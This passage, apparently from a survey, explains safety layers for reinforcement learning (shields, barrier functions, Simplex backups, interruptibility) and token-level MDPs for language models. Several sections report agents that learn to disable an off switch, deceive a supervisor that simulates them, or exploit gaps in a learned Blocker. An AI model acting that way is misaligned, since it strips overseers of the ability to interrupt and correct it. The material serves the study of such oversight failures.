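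The experiments used four simulated tasks. In two, the policy sets the velocity of a ball that must follow a moving target, along a line or inside a cube. In the other two, it fires the thrusters of a spaceship that must reach a target without touching the walls of a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. The researchers trained each policy ten times from different random starts. With the safety layer, no run violated a constraint. They also tried adding a penalty to the reward for coming near a boundary. They tested six widths for the penalty zone, and every width led to many violations. In the spaceship tasks, the learning algorithm found a good policy only with the safety layer.

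Dalal and colleagues measured these zero counts in experiments but did not prove a bound on violations. The model predicts one step ahead, but a spaceship with momentum may need several steps to stop. They therefore made the layer intervene early, at a distance of 0.1 from the edge for the ball and 0.05 for the spaceship, in spaces of width 1. A faster or heavier vehicle would need a wider margin, and the method does not compute how wide.

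To learn the slopes, the researchers first ran 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task, ending an episode whenever it violated a constraint. Violations therefore occurred while collecting this data, though not while training the policy. They suggest that in a real plant, the operator would set a conservative limit for this phase and let a cautious controller take over once the signal reached it. The variety of the data mattered more than the accuracy of the predictions. When the researchers repeated a single random action throughout each episode, the network predicted the signal better but the safety layer performed worse.

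### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the fixed margin with a limit on how fast the system may approach danger. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey the theory. The engineer chooses a function h of the state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. (This h has nothing to do with the history h of earlier sections.) At every moment, the action must satisfy

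rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and on the boundary it may not fall at all.

Suppose a controller directly sets the speed of a cart rolling towards a wall. Let h be the distance to the wall in metres, and let the highest permitted speed be α(h) = 0.5h metres per second. The cart may then travel at 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres away, and at 1 metre per second when it is 2 metres away. If it starts 10 metres away and always moves at the highest permitted speed, its distance after t seconds is 10e^(−0.5t), which never reaches zero.

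Mathematicians have known since the 1940s that a system stays in a set if h does not fall on the boundary. Some later methods extended this requirement to the whole set, which would stop the cart from approaching the wall at all. The newer condition lets it approach. Ames and colleagues report two theorems about it, both of which need some smoothness conditions:

- If some action satisfies the condition in every state, then any controller that always chooses such actions keeps the system in the safe set. If noise pushes the system out, the same controller brings it back.
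- If the safe set is closed and bounded, and some controller can keep the system inside it, then h satisfies the condition for some α.

By the second theorem, engineers who use barrier functions do not have to give up any such set that another method could keep safe.

The safety layer chooses, among the actions that satisfy the condition, the one closest to the main controller's proposal. In many mechanical systems, forces enter the equations of motion linearly, so this is the same kind of projection as in Dalal and colleagues' layer. It has a closed-form solution if there is one condition and no limit on the size of the action. However, the slopes come from known equations of motion rather than a trained network, and the guarantee holds only if those equations are right.

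Real actuators do have limits, and then the choice of h matters a great deal. Suppose the controller sets the cart's braking force instead of its speed. Distance alone is no longer a valid barrier function, because the cart could be 2 metres from the wall and too fast to stop. The engineer can subtract the braking distance:

h = distance − speed² / (2 × maximum deceleration)

A cart that is 10 metres away, moves at 8 metres per second and can decelerate at up to 5 metres per second squared has h = 10 − 6.4 = 3.6. At 10 metres per second, h is zero, and only full braking satisfies the condition. The function for a cart can be written in one line, but finding a suitable function for a walking robot with many joints can be the hardest part of the work.

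### Handing control to a backup policy

The Simplex architecture switches controllers instead of making small corrections. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller, a backup policy, and a decision module. The high-performance controller, which may be an unverifiable neural network, normally runs the system. The decision module monitors the state and the proposed actions, switches to the backup when a proposed action may lead to danger, and switches back once the system is safe and stable.

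In one famous example, the main controller is a human. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight over Arizona in May 2016, when an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic collision-avoidance system detected the coming impact, levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

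The system must switch to the backup policy while that policy can still keep it safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a recoverable set of states that all satisfy the safety rules. If the system starts in this set, the backup policy keeps it there. The set resembles the winning region of a classical shield, but it depends on the backup policy used, so a better backup can make it larger.

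The decision module checks only at intervals, so it also needs a margin for what can happen before the next check. A car heading towards a wall at 20 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it by 5 metres per second squared, needs 40 metres to stop. If the module checks every tenth of a second, and the main controller could accelerate by 3 metres per second squared in the meantime, the car could travel 2 metres further and then need about 41 metres to stop. The backup must therefore take over about 43 metres from the wall.

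With this margin, the system is in the recoverable set whenever the backup takes over, whatever the main controller did before. The proof relies on the backup policy and the recoverable set being correct, which requires the model behind them to be correct. Engineers can include a range of possible disturbances in the model, but this makes the recoverable set smaller.

A conservative estimate of the recoverable set causes unnecessary switches to the backup controller. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that conditions computed in advance are quick to check, but that their guarantees depend on the accuracy of the underlying certificates, the mathematical proofs that a region is safe. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove safety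 at runtime instead, so the backup controller need not be verified in advance. In one of their case studies, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of simulated F-16s even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

### Estimating the probabilities behind a shield

A safety layer that has to learn its model starts with little or no data. It can treat everything unfamiliar as dangerous, which slows the system down and may keep it from ever collecting the data that would show which actions are safe. Or it can let the system try unfamiliar actions, some of which will go wrong.

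The adaptive shields of August 2026 are mostly cautious at first. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes a finite MDP in which the engineers know which states can follow which, but not with what probability. As the system learns, a program counts the transitions and computes a range for each unknown probability. It then builds a shield from these ranges, and repeats the calculation every 1,000 episodes. Suppose an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper end and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower end and allows it.

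The researchers tried three ways of estimating the probabilities. All three approach the true values as the number of observations grows without limit, but only one has a guarantee for a finite amount of data. That method uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed frequency can differ from the true probability. In the experiments, its ranges should all contain the true probabilities at once with probability at least 90%.

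Such certainty takes a lot of data. In a model with 1,000 uncertain transitions, keeping the total probability of failure to at most 0.1 means that each range may fail with probability at most 0.1 / 1,000 = 0.0001. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a range of about ±0.22 after 100 observations of an action in a state, and ±0.022 after 10,000. Brorholt and colleagues therefore use another method by default, whose ranges narrow faster but carry no such guarantee.

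Even correct ranges would not limit the total risk. The shield allows an action if some policy could then keep the risk over the next 100 steps to at most 5%. Like Jansen and colleagues' shield, it ignores risk the system has already taken. If no action meets the 5% limit, it allows any action whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

In the first 1,000 episodes, a robust shield classifies almost every action as unsafe, so it relies heavily on this fallback. It also cannot distinguish actions that the data show to be risky from actions the system has hardly tried, so it may block a safe route forever. The researchers therefore let the system choose a random action 5% of the time, even one the shield would block. This removes the shield's protection at those steps, but it led the system to better routes in two of the five test environments.

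They repeated each experiment 100 times. In one environment, the system chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of slipping at every step. The final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes without a shield and in none with the adaptive shield. In another, the system collects rewards near a gravity well and must not crash into it. The final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes without a shield and in about 4% with the adaptive one. A shield built from the true probabilities was about as safe, at 4.5%, but its policy earned an average reward of 19.86, compared with 8.27 under the adaptive shield, which was built without knowing those probabilities.

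In a simulated aircraft task, the final policy under the adaptive shield was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, although the limit for each decision was 5%. Another plane changes altitude at random in this task, so the estimates improved slowly and the shield mostly used its fallback. The robust shield also made familiar routes look safer than unexplored ones, so it could keep the system on a mediocre route when a safer one existed.

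How far the shield looked ahead also mattered. Each road in the first environment takes 100 steps. When the shield looked 75 or fewer steps ahead, it did not stop the system from taking the dangerous road.

### Learning the dynamics with a backup in reserve

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), who also worked on the safety-level shield in the previous section, combine a learned model with a backup policy for systems with continuous states and actions. They assume that the equations of motion are unknown, but that there is a simple backup controller and a small region that the system never leaves while this controller is running.

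Their layer learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives each prediction together with a measure of its uncertainty. The uncertainty is large where the system has little experience. Before each action, the layer runs the following check:

1. It predicts where the system will be after the proposed action, as a cloud of possible states.
2. It predicts how this cloud will move and spread if the backup controller takes over for the next N steps.
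3. It allows the action if the cloud stays within the safety limits throughout and ends inside the backup's region. Otherwise the backup controller acts.

This is the Simplex idea with a recoverable set that the layer computes while the system runs. The system can leave the backup's small region as long as it can very probably return to it.

The designer allows a small probability of failure at each step, and the probability of failing at any point is at most the sum of these. With 0.0001 per step over 1,000 steps, the sum is 0.1, so the system stays safe with probability at least 0.9. The proof assumes that the system starts in the backup's region, that its dynamics change smoothly, and that Gaussian distributions describe the predictions well. It also assumes that the Gaussian processes are well calibrated, so that their stated uncertainty covers their real errors. They are not well calibrated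 early in training, and the learning curves show temporary safety violations until the system has collected enough data. The learning algorithm also starts with some random experience.

Instead of computing the clouds, one can simulate many random futures for each action and count the failures. For a failure probability of 0.00001 per step and 99% confidence, the formula that Goodall and Belardinelli cite requires about 460,000 simulations per check (they print 46,000), which would be far too slow.

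The table shows results for four of their ten tasks at the end of training. Each cell gives the average return and the share of runs that stayed safe. DMPS also relies on a backup policy, but it has the exact equations of motion, and the researchers removed all noise for it. PPO-Lagrangian has no safety layer and learns to stay within a cost budget, as in a constrained MDP.

| Task | Learned model with backup | DMPS | PPO-Lagrangian |
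|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a pole, target speed | 30.7 / 1.000 | 65.1 / 1.000 | 171.0 / 0.811 |
| Car in a valley | 91.3 / 1.000 | 81.2 / 1.000 | 73.2 / 0.884 |
| Navigation around an obstacle | 22.9 / 1.000 | 20.2 / 1.000 | 34.2 / 0.000 |
| Road with a speed limit | 23.0 / 1.000 | 22.8 / 1.000 | 22.9 / 0.000 |

The learned layer had no safety violations at this stage in any of the ten tasks. The first row shows that this can greatly reduce reward.

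In a simulated hopping robot with 11 state variables, the layer intervened at every step, so the backup controller kept the robot from falling and the trained policy never acted. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the quality of the backup and the small region in which they could verify it. Exact methods for finding the largest safe region take time that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The Gaussian processes also need more computation as variables are added, which Goodall and Belardinelli say starts to matter at about 20 variables.

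### Making each mistake once

Some environments have neither a known graph nor a backup policy. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, accept that a system will then make catastrophic mistakes, and try to ensure that it never makes the same one twice. Their shield blocks nothing at first. Whenever an action turns out to be catastrophic, the shield adds that state-action pair to a table and blocks it from then on.

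In a test on a grid where tiles occasionally contain lava, the shielded system never repeated a mistake, while every other algorithm repeated at least one within the first 200 episodes. Several of the others, including two designed to avoid risk, learned to stand almost still. The table is also easy to share. Ten systems using a common table reached the best policy about ten times faster than with separate tables, because each could avoid mistakes the others had already made.

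The guarantee covers only exact repeats, so it requires a finite set of situations that the system can recognise. A car on a real road never meets exactly the same situation twice. Shperberg and colleagues suggest adding a trained model that generalises from the recorded mistakes to similar ones, but such a model could block safe actions or allow a recorded mistake to be repeated.

Their method also assumes that someone can identify the action that caused the disaster, which may have come many steps before it. If a car is going too fast to stop, the mistake was the earlier acceleration, and blocking only the last action before the crash would not help. In the experiments, the environment labels each catastrophic action as it happens. Shperberg and colleagues expect that outside a simulation, experts like those who investigate aviation accidents will do this work.

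## How does a safety layer change what the system beneath it learns?

Designers often keep a safety layer running during training, because an untrained system makes the most mistakes. The system then learns partly from actions the layer chose, and it may learn something the designers did not intend.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a human shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so a robot that maximises its reward learns to stay indoors. The human intervened to protect the robot from the rain but still wanted it to bring in boxes.

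### The modified-action MDP

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, describe such situations by adding one element to the MDP. It is a function P_A that turns the policy's choice into the executed action:

P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that the system executes action a in state s under policy π

In an ordinary MDP, this function is just π(a | s). An action mask is a simple modification. Because the function takes the whole policy as input, it can also describe a supervisor who tests the policy in a simulator before letting it act. The model also covers unwanted changes, such as a damaged motor.

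A trained policy can avoid the safety layer's modifications in two ways. It can steer towards states where the layer interferes less, for instance by disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call a learning algorithm's preference for such policies an adversarial state incentive. The policy can also choose its outputs so that the layer doesn't intervene, for instance by behaving well whenever the supervisor simulates it. A preference for policies that do this is an adversarial policy incentive.

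### How each algorithm responds

Whether an algorithm has these incentives depends on its update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, keep a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the return from each action in each state. After the system executes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, the algorithm moves Q(s, a) a little towards a target. Sarsa has two versions here because the action the policy chooses in s′ may differ from the one the system executes.

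- **Q-learning:** r + γ × the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′
- **Virtual Sarsa:** r + γ × Q(s′, a′), with a′ drawn from the policy
- **Empirical Sarsa:** r + γ × Q(s′, a′), with a′ the action executed next

Suppose each job of the warehouse robot is a separate episode without discounting. Once outside, the robot can carry a box (reward 1) or go back empty-handed (reward 0), and the human forces it to go back half the time. All three algorithms learn the correct values of these two actions, because they record the action that was executed. But they don't all learn the same value for going outside. Q-learning uses the larger of the two values, which is 1. Virtual Sarsa also gets 1, because the policy would always choose to carry the box. Empirical Sarsa averages over the actions that were executed and gets 0.5. Sorting has a value of 0.6, so only empirical Sarsa keeps the robot indoors.

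Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the values of the unmodified MDP. The resulting policy acts as if the layer did not exist, so these algorithms have neither a state incentive nor a policy incentive. Empirical Sarsa accounts for the layer at later steps but not at the current one, where the policy picks the action with the highest Q-value. It therefore has a state incentive but no policy incentive. Its equations may also have no solution, in which case the convergence proof does not apply.

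Evolution strategies try out variants of a policy without using a table, measure the total reward of each, and move towards the variants that score well. Anything that raises the total improves a variant's score, including fooling the safety layer, so evolution strategies create both incentives.

The results for Q-learning and virtual Sarsa depend on two conditions. First, the algorithm must have a correct record of which action was executed. If the robot records "carry a box" when the human has sent it back, the value of carrying a box falls to 0.5, and even Q-learning keeps the robot indoors. Second, the system must keep executing every action in every state indefinitely, which it cannot do if the layer always blocks an action.

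### Experiments with a supervisor, an off switch and whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in a small environment with a flawed reward function. The system first chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the opposite of what it chose. It can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task honestly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. When the system enters reality, a supervisor simulates its policy and aborts the task if the policy would exploit the flaw, which gives the system a penalty of 3.

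All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended with the same policy. The average rewards in the table follow from the rules above, and the last row shows what the designers wanted.

| Algorithm | First choice | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
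| Evolution strategies | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |
| (Intended behaviour) | Reality | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |

Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa started with the intended behaviour only because of how the program broke ties, and then learned policies that earned less reward. Evolution strategies needed far more data but found the policy that deceives the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt consider the low-scoring policies of Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable, because the supervisor catches them and can see that the reward function is flawed.

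They also used two grid worlds from earlier work. In one, a supervisor may stop the system on its way to a goal unless the system first disables an off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky gives a small reward, but after drinking it 90% of the system's actions are random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone and drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. A designer who wants a system that leaves the switch alone and also avoids the whisky can get one by choosing, for each kind of modification, which action the algorithm records. Q-learning ignores the supervisor's interruptions if it records the action that was executed. With the whisky, if it records the action the policy chose, the randomness becomes part of the environment and Q-learning learns to avoid the bottle.

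Another test included REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. The system chose among rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the layer favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa ended with an average reward of −0.46, evolution strategies with 0.55, and REINFORCE with −0.54. REINFORCE's final policy was also unlike any of the others. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work, so their classification does not yet cover policy-gradient methods, which are widely used with neural networks.

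### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong had already proved the central result about Q-learning for interruptions, in which a substitute policy temporarily takes control. The executed policy is then a mixture:

executed policy = θ · I(s) · π_int + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π

Here π_int is the substitute policy, for example one that steps back from a cliff. I(s) is the probability that state s calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that the interruption takes effect. A learning system is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

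Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa, which corresponds to empirical Sarsa, is not. They fix Sarsa by drawing the next action in the update from the policy itself, as in virtual Sarsa. They also construct a theoretical agent that can learn in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, and show that it is safely interruptible in a weaker sense, where the loss vanishes only on average over time. They offer this agent as a counterexample to some writers' worry that a very capable system would necessarily resist being shut down.

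The probability θ that an interruption takes effect has to start below 1 and rise slowly. If an interruption always stopped the robot at the edge of the cliff, the robot would never gather data about what lies beyond. One proposed schedule is θ = 1 − c/log t, where t counts the steps and c is at most 1. With c = 1, about 7% of interruptions would still fail after a million steps. That may be acceptable for an operator who wants to move a robot out of the way, but not for a shield that has to prevent every crash. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the system can get from any state to any other, so they don't cover irreversible accidents.

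### A human who blocks and a network that imitates

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested human intervention on three Atari games. A human watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four hours. Whenever the learning agent was about to do something catastrophic, the human blocked the action and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the human's decisions and take over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

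Since nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, the researchers picked outcomes to forbid: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level of Road Runner. Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. When the human and then the Blocker oversaw them, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

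For comparison, the researchers trained agents that received the penalty but were not blocked after the human's phase ended. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which later training overwrites what a network learned earlier. Once an agent rarely enters the forbidden zone, it rarely receives the penalty that taught it to stay out. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. The Pong agent under the Blocker also kept attempting catastrophic actions, about 0.012 times per episode. When the researchers switched off learning, the rate fell to 0.003, and when they also made the agent always take its most probable action, it fell to zero. Always taking the most probable action did not help while learning continued.

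The game Road Runner shows how a learning system can find errors in its safety layer. Dying at the right moment lets the player repeat part of the first level, which earns more points than going on to the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen for the coyote to kill it. The Blocker missed these deaths, probably because the corner looked unlike its training images, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The agent found this strategy by trial and error, because only deaths the Blocker missed earned the extra points; it had not been designed to attack the Blocker. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which reduced the average death rate by a factor of 20.

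Human time limits the method. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as a product:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, the human had to watch the agent for about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples). An agent that already avoids most catastrophes would attempt one only about every 100,000 observations, so collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days. The human therefore has to watch for longer when the agent is safer at the start.

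Later methods use human interventions in robot training. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one called RLIF, which treats the start of each intervention as a negative reward, so the human's corrections need not be close to optimal. *UniIntervene++* trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, what to do instead, and when to return control, with a human ready to step in if that agent fails.

### Taking the shield away

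A shield can make training safer and faster. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training with and without a shield on a slippery grid with lava. The shielded agents reached a high reward early and had few accidents. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar advantage in a two-player version of Snake, where each snake must collect its own apples and avoid collisions. The shield, described earlier, computes risks while the game runs. A simple Q-learning agent trained with this shield won 96 of 100 test games with the shield in place, compared with 54 for an agent trained without one.

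They then asked whether a policy trained under a shield is safe without it. They trained several neural-network agents for 270,000 steps each. Each cell in the table gives the number of wins in 1,000 games for an agent whose rewards encouraged it to cut off the other snake.

| Training | Tested without a shield | Tested with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Ordinary shield | 698 | 906 |
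| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

All four policies did about equally well when tested with a shield, but in tests without one, the policy trained under an ordinary shield won far fewer games and collided more often than the policy trained without a shield. A more cautious agent, which earned its rewards mainly from apples, showed the same pattern.

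The reward function did include safety, since losing a game cost 100 points. But the shield blocked the moves that lead to collisions, so the agent hardly ever received this penalty. Q-learning can update the value of an action only after the system executes it. For a move that the shield always blocks, the network's estimate is a guess based on other moves and situations, and nothing corrects it if it is too high. Once the shield is gone, the policy may choose that move. This is the second condition in Langlois and Everitt's result at work: Q-learning can learn the values of the environment without the layer only if the layer sometimes lets every action through. (If the reward had not penalised collisions at all, training without a shield would not have taught the agent to avoid them either.)

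### Penalties for overruled actions

An obvious remedy is to give the agent the missing information. The rows marked "with penalties" used what Könighofer and colleagues call an informed shield. The agent received −100 for each blocked move, although it never executed those moves. The strict version blocked any move with a risk above 1%, and the lenient one blocked only moves with a risk above 50%.

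The penalties helped, but when the shield was removed, the policies trained with one still won fewer games than the policy trained without one. For the cautious agent, the strict informed shield greatly reduced collisions, while the lenient one did not. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty may come too early. The agent is penalized for a move that could lead to a collision several steps later, but it never experiences the collision, so the connection between the two is harder to learn. The Pong experiments suggest a second problem, because the agent kept attempting blocked actions even though it received a penalty for each one.

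Penalties have another use when a layer corrects continuous actions. Suppose a layer limits a turn to nine degrees. Proposals of 10 and 40 degrees both become a turn of nine and earn the same reward, so the learner has no reason to prefer the smaller excess. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction would make the 40-degree proposal score lower than the 10-degree one. Designers can also build the correction into the policy as the last layer of its network, so that the training algorithm can calculate how a change in the proposal would change the executed action. But near 40 degrees, a small change in the proposal doesn't change the executed turn, so such methods often add a penalty as well.

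### Keeping the layer in place

Designers can avoid the problem by never removing the layer. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that keeping the layer need not reduce long-run reward. The paper treats the layer φ as part of the environment and defines a filtered MDP, in which a system that proposes action a in state s receives the reward and next state that the action φ(s, a) would produce. The learning algorithm needs no information about the layer.

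Their theorem assumes a perfect filter, which replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves every safe action unchanged. An action is safe if the system can still avoid failure forever with certainty after taking it, as in a classical shield. The executed behaviour is therefore always safe, and any safe policy passes through unchanged, so the highest return in the filtered MDP equals the highest return of any safe policy. Because the filter doesn't change over time, the filtered MDP is an ordinary MDP, and an algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on this one. In experiments on a standard set of simulated robot tasks, Oh and colleagues observed no violations during training, and final performance matched or exceeded that of systems trained without a filter.

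A layer that blocks some safe actions may also block the best policy, so the theorem does not cover it. Könighofer and colleagues saw this effect in Snake, where the strictest shield kept the agent away from apples whenever there was a slight risk of collision, and the other snake sometimes finished first. The theorem also does not extend to tasks with a nonzero risk limit, because a layer cannot always enforce such a limit while leaving every safe policy unchanged, as the courtyard example showed.

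The theorem also applies only to the policy and the layer together. In the filtered MDP, a policy can propose a crash at every step and still be optimal, as long as the layer's replacements are the best actions. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) nevertheless describes two options, discarding the shield once the system has learned an optimal policy or keeping it as a runtime monitor. Discarding it is safe only if the policy avoids the blocked actions on its own, and the Snake results show that the policy may not.

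Training with the safety layer also helps if the layer will stay in place during deployment. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a controller trained without its safety filter kept attempting unsafe actions, so the system oscillated between the controller's choices and the filter's corrections. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robots to compete against opponents, therefore uses the same filter in training and deployment. Because corrections hinder the policy during training, it learns strategies that rarely trigger them.

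## Can a language model's writing be described as a Markov decision process?

Researchers who train language models describe a model's writing as an MDP, and the description formally fits, but they disagree about whether it adds anything. A language model writing an answer acts only on its own text, whereas the systems with safety layers described so far act on something outside themselves, such as a water tank, a road or a game board.

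### The token-level MDP

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, match each element of an MDP to a part of text generation:

- **State:** the prompt and all the tokens written so far.
- **Action:** the next token, chosen from the model's vocabulary.
- **Transition:** the program appends the chosen token to the text. P(s′ | s, a) is 1 for the resulting text and 0 for every other text.
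- **Reward:** usually 0 until the response ends, and then one score for the whole response. The score may be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or a number from a reward model.
- **Discount factor:** usually 1, because every response has a finite length.

The policy is the language model. An episode is one response, and it ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

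Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France. The model writes "Paris" with probability 0.9 and then the end marker with probability 0.8. The transition probabilities (P) are all 1, so the probability of this response is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the MDP formulation exact at this level, partly because the transitions are deterministic. A safety layer on a drone cannot change the wind, but this MDP has no such outside influence, so a layer that controls the choice of tokens controls everything that can happen within a response.

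Developers often add a small term to the reward at every token that penalises the model for giving that token a much higher probability than a reference model does. The reference model is usually the same model before reinforcement learning. Without this penalty, the model may learn to produce responses that score well only because the reward model has flaws.

### A separate state for every text

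The Markov property holds here because the state contains the whole history. The drawback, as with any process described this way, is the large number of states.

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of 1,000 tokens. The full model of Pac-Man, which was far too large for a shield to analyse, had about 10⁵⁰ states. No state can recur within a response, since each token makes the text longer. Two responses pass through the same state only if they begin with the same tokens.

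The states therefore form a tree whose branches never rejoin. Two drafts of an essay that differ in one early word remain in different states to the end, even if every later word is the same. A drone, by contrast, can reach the same cell by many routes, and a shield needs only one risk value for that cell. An algorithm cannot list all the states of a text and compute a value for each, as it can for the 602 states of the water tank, so it has to estimate the values, for example with a neural network that gives similar texts similar values.

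Deterministic transitions are useful in practice because a researcher can return a language model to any earlier state by giving it the same text again, and then sample as many continuations as the computing budget allows. Returning a real drone to an earlier state is much harder, because both its position and the wind would have to be the same.

### What a token contributes

If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the value of a partial response is the probability that the model will finish it correctly. *OPPO* (2026) defines the ideal credit for a token as the change in this value when the model writes the token:

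credit = V(text with the token) − V(text without it)

Suppose a model solves a maths problem half the time. In one attempt it picks a good method, makes an arithmetic slip and gives a wrong answer. The values might change as follows, with each step standing for several tokens.

| Point in the response | Value | Credit for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.5 | |
| After choosing the method | 0.8 | +0.3 |
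| After the slip | 0.1 | −0.7 |
| After the wrong answer | 0 | −0.1 |

The credits add up to −0.5, the final reward of 0 minus the starting value of 0.5. Training with these values could make the good method more likely and the slip less likely. Working out which actions led to the reward is called credit assignment, a classic problem in reinforcement learning.

### The response as a single choice

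A language model's writing can also be described as a contextual bandit, mentioned in the first section, with the prompt as the context and the entire response as one action. This description has no intermediate states, but it has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible actions for responses of 1,000 tokens.

A response has the same probability whether we treat each token as an action or the whole response as one action, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The two descriptions also have the same best policy if the reward depends only on the finished response. A language model would lose nothing by fixing all its tokens in advance, because nothing happens during the response except its own choices, whereas a drone that fixed all its moves before take-off couldn't react to the wind.

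Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, shows that the two descriptions also lead to the same training updates on average. He starts from the policy gradient, the formula for how to change the network's weights to increase the expected reward. When transitions are deterministic and the reward is for the finished response, the token-level formula becomes the bandit formula. Cai concludes that a full response is better viewed as one action. He adds that developers draw prompts independently from a fixed dataset, so a response doesn't affect which prompt comes next. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds the token-level and bandit gradients fundamentally analogous.

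But equal averages do not settle the matter. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, can also train a drone by multiplying the update for every action by the flight's total return. These updates are correct on average, even though a flight is a sequence of decisions. They are also noisy, because good actions in a bad flight count as bad. Estimating state values reduces this noise, and the bandit description has no states partway through a response whose values could be estimated.

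The two descriptions also differ when developers reuse responses from a slightly older version of the model. The developers must correct for the change in each response's probability, which is the product of the factors by which its tokens' probabilities changed. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) shows that the usual token-level correction replaces this product with a sum, which is accurate only for small changes. If each token has become 0.1% more likely, a response of 100 tokens is 1.105 times as likely, and the sum gives 1.1. For 1,000 tokens, the true factor is about 2.72 and the sum gives 2.

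### The argument that the MDP is degenerate

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of what developers call reinforcement learning for language models is close to supervised learning. Its main example is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1.

GRPO has the model write a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each one. The advantage of response i compares its score with the rest of the group:

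Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores

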